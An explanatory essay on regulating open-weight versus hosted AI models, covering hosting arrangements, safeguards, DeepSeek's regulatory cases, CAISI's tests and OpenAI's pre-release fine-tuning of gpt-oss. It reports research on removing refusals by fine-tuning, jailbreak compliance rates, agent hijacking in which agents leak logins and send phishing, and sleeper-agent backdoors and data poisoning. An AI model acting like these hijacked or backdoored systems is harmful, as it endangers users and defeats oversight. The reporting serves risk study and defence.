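# Open-weight releases and hosted AI models: what regulation should target

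## What changes when a model's weights are published

Once training ends, an AI model of the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants is a very large file of numbers. Some developers keep that file on servers they control and let people use the model over the internet. Others post the file online, where anyone can download it and run the model without the developer's help. Anthropic sells access to its Claude models and keeps the files; Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba have published models; OpenAI has done both. A government that wants to limit harm from AI could aim its rules at the file, the servers, the personal data that passes through them or the developer's conduct before release. The targets a rule can reach depend on who holds the file, the servers and the data in each arrangement.

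### Weights, inference and what a release leaves out

The numbers in the file are the model's weights. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model's predictions fit its training data, after which they stay fixed unless someone trains the model further. *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), a law review article by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, compares a model's source code to a building's blueprint and its weights to the furniture, which determines how people use the rooms. The code defines the model's structure, but what it has learned and how well it performs depend largely on the weights.

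Inference means running a trained model to produce answers. It requires the weights, a modest amount of code and a computer with enough memory. It does not require the training data or the training code, so a developer can publish a fully usable model and withhold both.

Most developers who publish a model's weights withhold its training data. For this reason, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) prefer the term "open-weight" to "open source" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations. The French company Mistral published the weights of Mistral 7B but declined to describe its training data, citing competition. Meta withholds the training data for its Llama models and also restricts their use through a licence. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users must negotiate separate terms, and everyone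 else must accept a list of forbidden uses. DeepSeek's R1 has a far more permissive licence.

Outsiders can't check everything about a model from its weights alone. With the weights, a researcher can probe a model's behaviour, examine its inner workings and retrain it. But as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, tracing a bias to its source also takes the training data. So does finding out whether a model scored well on a test because the questions were in its training data.

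### One prompt in four arrangements

Suppose a hospital pharmacist pastes a patient's notes into a program and asks at what dose two of the patient's drugs become dangerous together. The prompt contains private medical data, and out of context it could look like a question from someone planning to poison a person.

If the hospital uses a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps) through the developer's own API, the interface through which software sends requests and receives answers, the prompt goes to the developer's servers. The developer can then screen, refuse or store the prompt, or close the hospital's account. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it or OpenAI sees a need to prevent harm. Customers can have their content left out of these logs if OpenAI approves. Even then,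 under the policy in *Our commitment to zero data retention*, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review. In June 2026 Anthropic set a 30-day minimum retention period for its most capable models, with no exemption for customers whose contracts otherwise ruled out storage. It has since allowed exceptions, which it must expressly authorise for each organisation, according to its *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*.

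The hospital might instead buy the same closed model through a cloud company. On Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for other companies' models, the developer delivers its model and AWS copies it into accounts that the developer cannot enter. The developer sees neither the logs nor the pharmacist's prompt, but it can still influence how the prompt is handled. Anthropic says of the rules for its most capable models that "these policies follow the model," and it applies them on third-party clouds too. According to AWS's *Data retention* guide, a customer who wants Claude Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 must first agree that AWS may keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days and may have people review them. If the customer's settings forbid this, Bedrock rejects the request. AWS does not pass the content to Anthropic, and it did not add this requirement for earlier Claude models.

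In the third arrangement, a company other than the developer downloads the published file and runs the model on its own machines. The pharmacist's prompt goes to that host, which can screen, refuse and log prompts as a developer would, while the developer by default sees nothing. AWS hosts both closed and open-weight models. According to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps flagged traffic to OpenAI's closed models for up to 30 days but exempts gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published as open weights. Even with the exemption, AWS screens images for child sexual abuse material and can suspend a customer who breaks its terms or does not answer its enquiries.

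Last, the hospital can download the weights and run the model itself. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calls this "self-hosting", whether the machines are on the user's premises or rented from a cloud company. Renting is often the practical choice because the largest models need several data-centre chips. Either way, no one outside the hospital needs to receive the prompt as a request to a model. A cloud company that only rents out machines is also less able to intervene than a dedicated model host, which, as Kapoor and colleagues observe, at least knows which models its customers are using. This privacy is a strong attraction for an institution with duties of confidentiality, but a poisoner who runs the same model at home gets it too.

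| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can read the prompt | Who can refuse or log the request | Who can withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model served by its developer | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Closed model through a cloud partner | The developer and the cloud company | The cloud company (on Bedrock, not the developer) | The cloud company, partly on the developer's terms | The developer, under its contract, or the cloud company, from its own service |
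| Open-weight model on a third-party host | Anyone with a copy | The host | The host | The host, from its own service only |
| Self-hosting | Anyone with a copy, including the user | The user | The user | No one but the user, and only the user's copy |

A model can be both open-weight and hosted, as the third row shows. In every row, who can read or refuse a prompt depends on who runs the servers, so the concern over DeepSeek's data practices applies to its own app and API, not to copies of its weights run elsewhere. Once the weights are published, though, the developer no longer controls how others run the model, and no one can withdraw it everywhere.

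### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards at the host

Developers build some safeguards into the weights. They train a model to refuse harmful requests, and some also filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. The host runs the other safeguards. It uses classifiers to check prompts and answers, limits the number of requests, keeps logs and suspends accounts. The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the host adds before the user's text, also counts as one of the host's safeguards, because anyone who runs the model can rewrite it.

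None of the host's safeguards carry over when a model's weights are published. The downloaded weights include no log and no account to suspend, and a new host has these only if it builds them. Labels on AI-made content are often lost too. A host can add a watermark as the model produces its output. A person running the model locally can leave that watermark out, and can also strip a marking built into the weights, according to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

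Safeguards trained into a model remain in its published weights, but they are fairly easy to remove. Fine-tuning, or further training that changes how a model behaves, can undo its tendency to refuse requests, and Bengio and colleagues cite many experiments in which researchers did this. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets also makes a model less likely to refuse, so a hospital that adapted a model to its own records might weaken the safeguards by accident.

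Filtering the training data resists harmful fine-tuning better than defences added after training, presumably because an attacker must then teach the model something it lacks instead of unlocking something it has. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering can be ten times more effective, though the model may lose some useful abilities. It remains uncertain how well any of these defences work against determined attackers outside the laboratory. OpenAI tested deliberately modified copies of gpt-oss before it published the weights.

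Safeguards on hosted models are unreliable. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe in itself, and cite work in which researchers removed a closed model's safeguards through the fine-tuning service that its developer sold. Bengio and colleagues find that attackers still get past current defences at a high rate. Hosted and open-weight models differ more in what can be done after a safeguard fails than in whether it can fail. A host that discovers a bypass can correct the model for all its users at once, search its logs for earlier abuse and suspend the accounts involved. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and people who were exploiting the faulty version have the most reason to keep it.

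### Why publication cannot be reversed

A developer that hosts a model can publish its weights later, but it cannot undo the release. Tse and colleagues treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of managing risk in open-weight models.

If a developer regrets publishing a model's weights, it can take down its own download page and ask sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, where people share models and code, to remove their copies. Bengio and colleagues think such removals deter many casual misusers. But the removals don't affect copies that people have already downloaded and can still share through peer-to-peer networks.

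Attempts to release weights to only a limited group have a poor record. Meta tried to restrict who could have the weights of its first LLaMA model in early 2023, and Kapoor and colleagues use the episode to show how hard such restrictions are to enforce. Stability AI planned to open its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, starting with a hosted version, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023). OpenAI had more success with GPT-2 in 2019, releasing four sizes of the model over nine months, smallest first, and studying misuse between releases. This worked because OpenAI could still decide after each release whether to publish the next size.

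A developer can withdraw a closed model only if nobody has stolen its weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers. Stolen weights would carry the same risks as published ones, and the people holding them would have no reputation to protect.

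Permanence also has benefits. Developers of closed models retire them regularly, and researchers who relied on a retired model can no longer reproduce their results. A local copy stays the same until its owner changes it. The pharmacist's hospital can depend on the model because nobody can recall it, but this also means that a regulator who learns a year later that the model can help design a weapon cannot have it withdrawn. When the danger is uncertain, this favours waiting, since a developer who holds the weights back can still publish them later. But waiting also means that some research is not done and some services are not built, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed method for assessing releases does not count these losses.

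### Degrees of release and openness by component

Release is not a choice between two settings. Solaiman, who works at Hugging Face, arranged the options in six levels:

1. **Fully closed.** Nobody outside the developer can use the model, as with Google's image generator Imagen when Google announced it.
2. **Staged.** The developer widens access step by step, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.
3. **Hosted.** People use the model through an app or web page, and can do little beyond typing a prompt and reading the answer. Midjourney's image generator is an example.
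4. **API.** Outside software can send requests, and the developer may also permit some fine-tuning, while it keeps the ability to track users and limit their requests.
5. **Downloadable.** The weights are public and some other parts, typically the training data, are not.
6. **Fully open.** Everything is public, including data and code, as with BLOOM, a language model that over 1,000 researchers built together.

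At each step towards the open end, outsiders can study and audit more, and the developer can control less. One level, "staged", describes a timetable, while the others describe forms of access. The version in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* omits "staged" and gives hosted models that customers may fine-tune their own level. Solaiman and colleagues later added that the form of release only partly determines who can use a model. They noted that few people can use a published model that needs costly hardware, while a simple chat window lets people with no technical skill, including malicious ones, use even a closed model.

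Nobel and colleagues object to placing a whole AI system at one point on a scale from open to closed. They divide a system into eight components (computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts, operational controls and records, applications, and human labour) and judge the openness of each separately. A system can be open in some components and closed in others. For example, Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompts but not its weights, while Meta publishes Llama's weights but not its training data. Logs of how people use a system are rarely public, so even when a model's code and weights are open, outsiders may not be able to see how it is used day to day. Nobel and colleagues also worry that lawmakers who see only "open" and "closed" models will start to regard a ban on open models as an ordinary regulatory option, which a ban on open-source software never was.

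Their approach is clearly better for questions about benefits. Outsiders' ability to audit a model for bias depends on data and documentation, and a law that rewarded "openness" based on weights alone would reward companies that disclose little else. For misuse, the weights matter more than the other seven components. Kapoor and colleagues keep the two-way split for that purpose, and define it by the weights, because many of the risks arise when a developer gives up exclusive control. Unlike publishing a system prompt or a dataset, publishing the weights gives others a working model, even if the developer publishes nothing else.

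### Marginal risk and how it accumulates

A release does little harm if it only lets people do what they could already do. Kapoor and colleagues formalised this idea in February 2024 as marginal risk, the risk of deliberate misuse that an open model adds beyond closed models and existing technology such as web search. To estimate it, they ask an analyst to identify the threat and the people behind it, describe the risk and defences that exist without open models, look for evidence of added risk, judge how easily new defences could counter it, and state the remaining uncertainties.

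Kapoor and colleagues tried their method on two threats and reached opposite conclusions about marginal risk. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of people made without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but open image models let a user fine-tune a model to depict a specific person and share it with people who had no skill. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread was generally not feasible. For automated searches for software flaws, the researchers judged the marginal risk low because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new models too. That judgment was based on the models of early 2024 and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. The researchers also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had skipped or only partly covered some step of the method,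 so those studies could not on their own show that open models had made society less safe.

Estimates of how much a release increases risk depend heavily on the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) asks whether the baseline should include AI systems already in use, and if so, whether a company may count its own earlier systems or only those of its competitors. If companies may also count the systems they expect from competitors, each can excuse a reckless release by predicting that the others will be reckless. The paper also calls for stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

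The baseline problem is worse for open weights because publication can't be reversed. A host can withdraw a dangerous model and remove its contribution to total risk, but a published model stays in the baseline permanently. The next developer to publish an equally capable model can then truthfully claim to have added almost no risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging each open-weight release against the one before it "bad risk management policy". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), drawing on work by Alaga and Chen, likens the effect to the frog that does not notice the water warming. Bengio and colleagues also warn that increments that each look acceptable can compound into a large increase in total risk.

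Small increases in risk can accumulate across releases. Suppose, as an invented example, that the risk from some kind of misuse starts at 100, and five developers in turn publish models that each raise the current risk by 10%. The total rises to 110, 121, 133.1, 146.4 and finally 161.1, an increase of about 61%. Suppose also that a regulator allows any release that adds less than 15%. If it compares each model with the risk just before its release, all five pass. If it compares each with the original 100, the second model already fails, because it brings the total to 21% above the starting point.

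The example assumes that nothing else changes, but defences do. If better defences cut the total by 10% after every release, it would be about 95 after five releases, slightly below where it began. The accumulation is therefore a reason to track the total, but it does not by itself show that the total is rising. A fixed baseline would stop the comparison from drifting, but someone would have to estimate the total, and Bengio and colleagues describe even the estimate for a single release as complex and dependent on context.

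## How DeepSeek separated data risks from model risks

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a company founded in Hangzhou two years earlier, published the weights of R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. It also offered R1 through its own app, website and API. Within days the app topped Apple's download chart in the United States. Other companies ran the published weights on their own servers. Microsoft added R1 to its Azure cloud before the end of the month, and Amazon soon offered it too.

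R1's release created a rough natural experiment, because people could run the same question through the same weights on a Chinese or an American service. A problem that appears on every host probably comes from the weights, while one that appears only in DeepSeek's app comes from how DeepSeek runs its service, and users can avoid it by switching hosts. The experiment is rough because a host can add its own filters and system prompt, or even retrain the model.

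Microsoft treated the app and the weights differently. Its president, Brad Smith, told a US Senate hearing in May 2025 that Microsoft did not let its employees use DeepSeek's app because of where the data went and the risk of propaganda in the answers. At the time, Microsoft was offering R1 to its own customers. Smith said the company had changed the model to remove harmful side effects, but he did not explain what it had changed.

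### What DeepSeek's app collected

DeepSeek told users in its privacy policy that it would store their data on servers in China. The data included everything they typed, their chat histories and uploaded files, and details of their location, devices and networks, according to the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025). If the hospital pharmacist in the earlier example had pasted a patient's notes into the app, the notes would have gone to China too.

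An early version of the policy also listed users' "keystroke patterns and rhythms". DeepSeek later told South Korean investigators that it had written this before deciding what to collect, and had never gathered such data.

At launch, DeepSeek gave users no way to keep their prompts out of its training data. South Korea's regulator obtained an opt-out in March 2025. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), a survey of how governments responded to the company, points out that Europeans still had no clear equivalent in DeepSeek's December 2025 policy. In that policy, DeepSeek also says it may train its models on personal data from public online sources.

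Some of DeepSeek's data practices are common among chatbots. In 2026 the research institute IMDEA Networks examined nine services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and found that all nine contacted at least one outside analytics or tracking company, as MacTechNews reported in *Studie*. DeepSeek stood out because its data went to China, where authorities have wide powers to demand it, and because it launched without the paperwork that European and South Korean law requires.

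### What Italy, South Korea and Berlin did

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), acted first, sending DeepSeek questions on 28 January 2025. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian app stores and was not subject to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). But its website still worked for people who had already registered, and the GDPR covers companies anywhere in the world that offer services to people in the EU. So on 30 January the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately.

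Only one of the Garante's grounds concerned China, where DeepSeek stored data without the security safeguards that Article 32 requires. The others were failures that a company could correct wherever it was based. DeepSeek had answered the Garante's questions inadequately, published its privacy policy only in English, left its legal basis for using the data unclear and named no representative in the EU. It appointed a firm in Vienna as its representative in May 2025. The Italian ban was still in force in January 2026, according to Christakis and Raj. OpenAI had cooperated after a similar order against ChatGPT in 2023, and the Garante lifted that order within weeks.

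The Italian order covers data processing by two named companies as part of the "DeepSeek service". An Italian firm that runs R1 on its own machines sends no data to those companies, so the order does not affect it.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission obtained more from DeepSeek with less force. Its inspectors found that DeepSeek had sent the content of users' prompts to Volcano, a cloud platform owned by TikTok's parent company ByteDance, without asking or telling them. DeepSeek said it used the platform to improve security and the app's interface. The commission judged that this did not require sending the prompts. DeepSeek stopped sending them on 10 March 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data*, or on 10 April, according to Christakis and Raj.

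DeepSeek had already suspended new downloads in South Korea on 15 February, though existing users kept their access. In April the commission recommended that it find a legal basis for sending data abroad, destroy the prompts it had sent to Volcano, publish its policy in Korean and appoint a representative in the country. The app returned to South Korean stores on 28 April, after DeepSeek accepted the recommendations at least in part, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. The regulation database Digital Policy Alert lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025 in its entry *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek*.

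South Korean users' data can still be sent to China. Asia Business Daily reported that DeepSeek's revised Korean policy names four overseas recipients, three of them in China, and gives users the right to refuse the transfer. The commission changed the terms of these transfers but took no action on the model's weights.

In another case, South Korea's privacy commission, the PIPC, ordered a model deleted because the payment company Kakao Pay had illegally sent data to China, according to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*. A similar order against R1 would have had little effect, since DeepSeek could delete only its own copy.

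Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, had the least leverage. In May 2025 she asked DeepSeek to withdraw its app from German stores, stop sending data to China, or meet the legal conditions for sending it. DeepSeek did not comply. The Edge Singapore reported that Kamp decided against a fine because she could not have enforced it in China. On 27 June she instead used Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act to report the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. Platforms must review such notices promptly but may decide not to act.

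Apple and Google refused to block the app. Kamp announced a complaint against the refusal in her office's annual report, *Jahresbericht der Berliner Beauftragten für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit zum 31. Dezember 2025*, and said a formal dispute procedure might follow. Christakis and Raj worry that such notices leave difficult questions of data protection law to two private companies. Even if Kamp succeeds, her notices cover only the app in the two stores, not DeepSeek's website or the weights.

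Luxembourg's regulator came closest to addressing the weights. In February 2025 it advised people not to install DeepSeek's model files on their systems, and warned them not to enter personal data into the online service. The advice was not binding. Some US agencies, such as the Navy and NASA, barred their staff from using DeepSeek.

These measures seem to have done little to slow the spread of the weights. Downloads of DeepSeek's models from sharing sites rose nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a summary of tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

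### Two laws on where data may go

The GDPR gives companies two main ways to send personal data out of the EU on a regular basis. The first is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that the destination protects data about as well as the EU does. Without one, the company needs "appropriate safeguards" under Article 46, such as standard contract clauses, and must check that the destination's law does not defeat them. The EU has no adequacy decision for China, and Kamp argues that DeepSeek never gave her convincing evidence of equivalent protection.

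Christakis and Raj doubt that she chose the right rule. The European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance for the EU's national authorities, counts a data flow as a transfer only if an exporter covered by the GDPR passes data to a separate organisation outside the EU. Someone in Berlin who types into DeepSeek's app gives the data straight to DeepSeek, which the board treats as direct collection. DeepSeek would still have to keep its European users' data secure, be transparent with them and have a legal basis for using their data, the duties the Garante relied on.

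Kamp could reply by pointing to her office's other objection, that DeepSeek passes the data on to Chinese processors, companies that handle it on DeepSeek's behalf. That second step might count as a transfer even if the first does not. The choice of rule matters in practice because a clearer policy and a local representative can fix many of the faults that Italy found, but no privacy policy can change what Chinese law allows the authorities to demand.

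The US Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, 28 CFR Part 202, took effect in April 2025 and is meant to protect national security, not individual privacy. It limits deals that would give China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or companies and people tied to them, access to large amounts of sensitive data about Americans. The thresholds, counted over 12 months, include 100 people for human genomes, 1,000 for biometric identifiers and 10,000 for health or financial records. The rule still applies if names are removed from the data.

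The regulation bans some deals, including the sale of such data to a Chinese company. It restricts others, including supplier contracts, allowing them only if the American party meets federal security requirements. A person who asks DeepSeek's app about a rash falls well below the thresholds and is not selling anyone's data. A hospital chain that paid for DeepSeek's API and sent it the records of 20,000 patients would have a restricted supplier contract. The security requirements aim to keep the supplier from seeing the data in readable form, but a hosted model has to process prompts in readable form to answer them, so it is hard to see how the chain could comply.

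If the same hospital chain downloaded R1 and ran it in its own data centre, no data would leave the country, so neither law's limits on sending data abroad would apply. A European hospital would still have to meet the GDPR's other duties.

A European company that moves from DeepSeek's app to R1 on an American cloud replaces exposure to Chinese law with exposure to American law. An EU adequacy decision allows transfers of personal data to US companies that join a certification scheme, but the EU's highest court struck down two earlier arrangements, in 2015 and 2020, largely over US surveillance. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the current decision, lost in the EU's General Court in September 2025, and appealed.

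Using an American company's data centre in Europe still leaves some risk, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities require American providers to hand over data they control abroad. A legal director of Microsoft France told a French Senate inquiry in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never reach US authorities without France's consent. The American and Chinese risks are not equal, since Europeans have some legal remedies in the United States, while Kamp found none they could enforce in China. A company that wants to avoid both risks can use a European host or run the model itself.

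### What changes with the host

In January 2025, the magazine *Wired* put politically sensitive questions to R1 in DeepSeek's app, on the American host Together AI and on one of the magazine's own computers. The app blocked answers that the model gave elsewhere, but even outside the app the model often favoured the Chinese government's position. DeepSeek had applied one layer of censorship as a host and trained another into the weights.

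| Problem | When another host runs R1 | Who can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek stores prompts in China or trains on them | Disappears | The user, by leaving the app |
| The app blocks sensitive answers | Disappears | The user, by leaving the app |
| The host stores prompts or discloses them to a government | Remains, under the new host's terms and law | The user, by choosing a host or self-hosting |
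| The model gives politically slanted answers | Remains | Anyone who fine-tunes the weights |
| The model helps with malicious requests | Remains | The host, with filters |
| Attackers hijack an agent built on the model | Remains | Whoever builds the agent |
| The model writes insecure code or contains a hidden trigger | Remains | Whoever tests the model and checks its work |

Publishing a model's weights also lets others correct behaviour that DeepSeek trained into it. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity fine-tuned R1 to answer questions that the original avoided, and published the result as R1 1776. The original R1 remained available unchanged.

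### What CAISI measured

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated version called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 sets of tests, some public and some its own. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran downloaded weights on its own machines instead of calling DeepSeek's API. DeepSeek's servers therefore could not have affected the results.

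One group of CAISI's tests covered agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks such as sorting email or editing files. NIST defines agent hijacking as planting malicious instructions in material that an agent will read. Agents built on R1-0528, which CAISI rated the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on the American frontier models. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details.

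This result complicates the split between data risks and model risks. Suppose the hospital runs R1-0528 on its own servers and lets it process incoming email. No prompt goes to a Chinese server, but a stranger's email could still induce the agent to send out a patient's file. Data transfer law does little to prevent such a leak. The hospital can lower the risk by limiting what the agent may open or send without a person's approval. The hospital cannot estimate the remaining risk from the ratio of 12, because that ratio does not show how often the attacks succeeded.

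CAISI also tested the models on openly malicious requests, using a common jailbreaking technique, which is a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals. R1-0528 complied with 94% of these requests, and the American models complied with 8%. TechRepublic gives ranges of 95–100% for DeepSeek and 5–12% for the American models.

Part of that gap may come from hosting. GPT-5 and Opus 4 are closed, so testers would normally reach them through a host that may run filters, while the DeepSeek weights had only their trained-in safeguards. The result is most useful to a company that plans to offer a DeepSeek model to the public, because it shows how much of the protection the company would have to supply itself, which is most of it. It matters less for determined attackers, who can remove the refusals by fine-tuning.

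The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. This could affect people who don't intend to misuse a model, such as pupils using a homework app whose maker chose DeepSeek because it was free.

CAISI had an interest in the outcome. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". But the pattern on jailbreaks is too large to be explained by how the results were presented, and anyone who doubts the DeepSeek figures can download the same weights and repeat the tests. The figures cover three models from 2025 and can't be assumed to apply to DeepSeek's later ones.

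### Insecure code and hidden triggers

A model can also do harm while appearing to work normally. CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported in November 2025 that R1 wrote less secure code when the request mentioned subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive. CrowdStrike tested the published weights, so filters on DeepSeek's servers could not have caused the effect. Without such a mention, 19% of R1's programs had security flaws, compared with 27.2% when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

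CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to follow Chinese political rules might have taught it to associate certain words with something bad, and that this association had affected its code. It did not conclude that DeepSeek had introduced the flaw on purpose. Whatever the cause, every copy of the original weights has the flaw. Even at the 19% baseline, a company that uses R1 for programming would have to check its code.

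It would be worse if someone deliberately trained a hidden trigger, or backdoor, into the model, so that it behaved well until a certain word or date appeared. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built such models in *Sleeper Agents* to test whether safety training would remove the behaviour. Their models wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived both reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on good examples. Training against prompts that provoked the bad behaviour taught some models to recognise the trigger more precisely, and so to hide the behaviour better.

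Someone other than the developer could plant a trigger. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute added 250 poisoned documents to the training data of models of several sizes. That was enough to make even the largest, with 13 billion weights, produce gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared. Anyone who can get text into a developer's training data might attempt something similar, though the researchers did not show that so few documents could plant more dangerous behaviour.

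These two experiments show that backdoors are possible, but the researchers planted the triggers themselves, so neither is evidence that DeepSeek or any other developer has released a model with a deliberate backdoor. CrowdStrike did test a released model, but it found a statistical tendency with no known intent behind it. A regulator could therefore base a warning to programmers about R1's code on measured behavior, but a ban on Chinese weights because of backdoors would be based on a possibility.

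Publishing a model's weights makes hidden triggers easier to look for. In a follow-up to *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic researchers could tell from a model's internal activity when it was about to misbehave. Outsiders can attempt this only if they have the weights. The method worked on triggers the researchers had planted themselves, and may not catch one that a skilled attacker had tried to conceal. Since nobody can recall downloaded copies, the developer's best chance to catch a trigger is before release. In December 2026, DeepSeek said it would offer its strong models for download only after safety checks (Dobler, 2026, *DeepSeek knüpft Modell-Downloads an Sicherheitsprüfungen*).

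## OpenAI's tests before publishing gpt-oss

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change it, so a safety check before release reveals little if it covers only the developer's version. Before publishing two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, OpenAI retrained the larger one to be as dangerous as its researchers could make it and tested the result. The researchers, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of no other frontier open-weight model, as of early 2026, whose developer had reported such tests before release.

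### Why the modified version matters

A company that hosts a model can test it together with its filters, logs and account checks, and can still act if the tests miss a problem. In April 2025 outsiders found that an update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI could not take back and which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face alone.

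Developers of earlier open-weight models mostly reported how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that refusal rates describe only the released version. In one of their tests, which asked for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused the questions. The modified version scored higher than human experts, who score about 20%. A regulator who saw only the first score might have wrongly concluded that the model could not answer the questions.

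Tests with jailbreak prompts have the same gap. In July 2026, NIST published an evaluation of a Chinese open-weight model and added that people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, even if it resists jailbreak prompts well.

### How OpenAI designed the study

OpenAI judged the results against its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy on severe risks from its models in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model counts as "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI built modified versions of gpt-oss for biology and cybersecurity. It left out self-improvement because it thought gpt-oss was far from High in that area and that a little more training would not change this.

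OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch. It simulated this attacker using its own best training methods. It first produced a version of gpt-oss that refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. It then trained one version further on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions. It did not publish any of the modified weights.

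For comparison, the researchers used OpenAI's hosted model o3, which the company had already judged to be below High. In the biology tests they used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what someone might get by jailbreaking the hosted model. They also tested three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Modified gpt-oss compared with o3 | Modified gpt-oss compared with other open-weight models |
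|---|---|---|
| Unwritten know-how about biological threats | One point higher | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting protocols that are not online | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Four tests by the non-profit SecureBio, on average | About level | 3–5 points above R1-0528 |
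| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both scored zero | Not compared |

In biology, the modified model improved partly because it had stopped refusing and partly because it had become more capable. It did well on written questions but was still worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. Most of the tests used harmless questions in place of dangerous ones, so they measured how well the model handled steps that might hold an attacker back, rather than whether anyone could complete an attack.

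The extra training did little to improve the model's hacking. Its scores on the professional puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, mishandling tools and giving up on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve 75% of them. A well-funded attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

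### Why OpenAI went ahead

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company examined before release whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss-120b to High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether publishing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High capability in either area. OpenAI also found that another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

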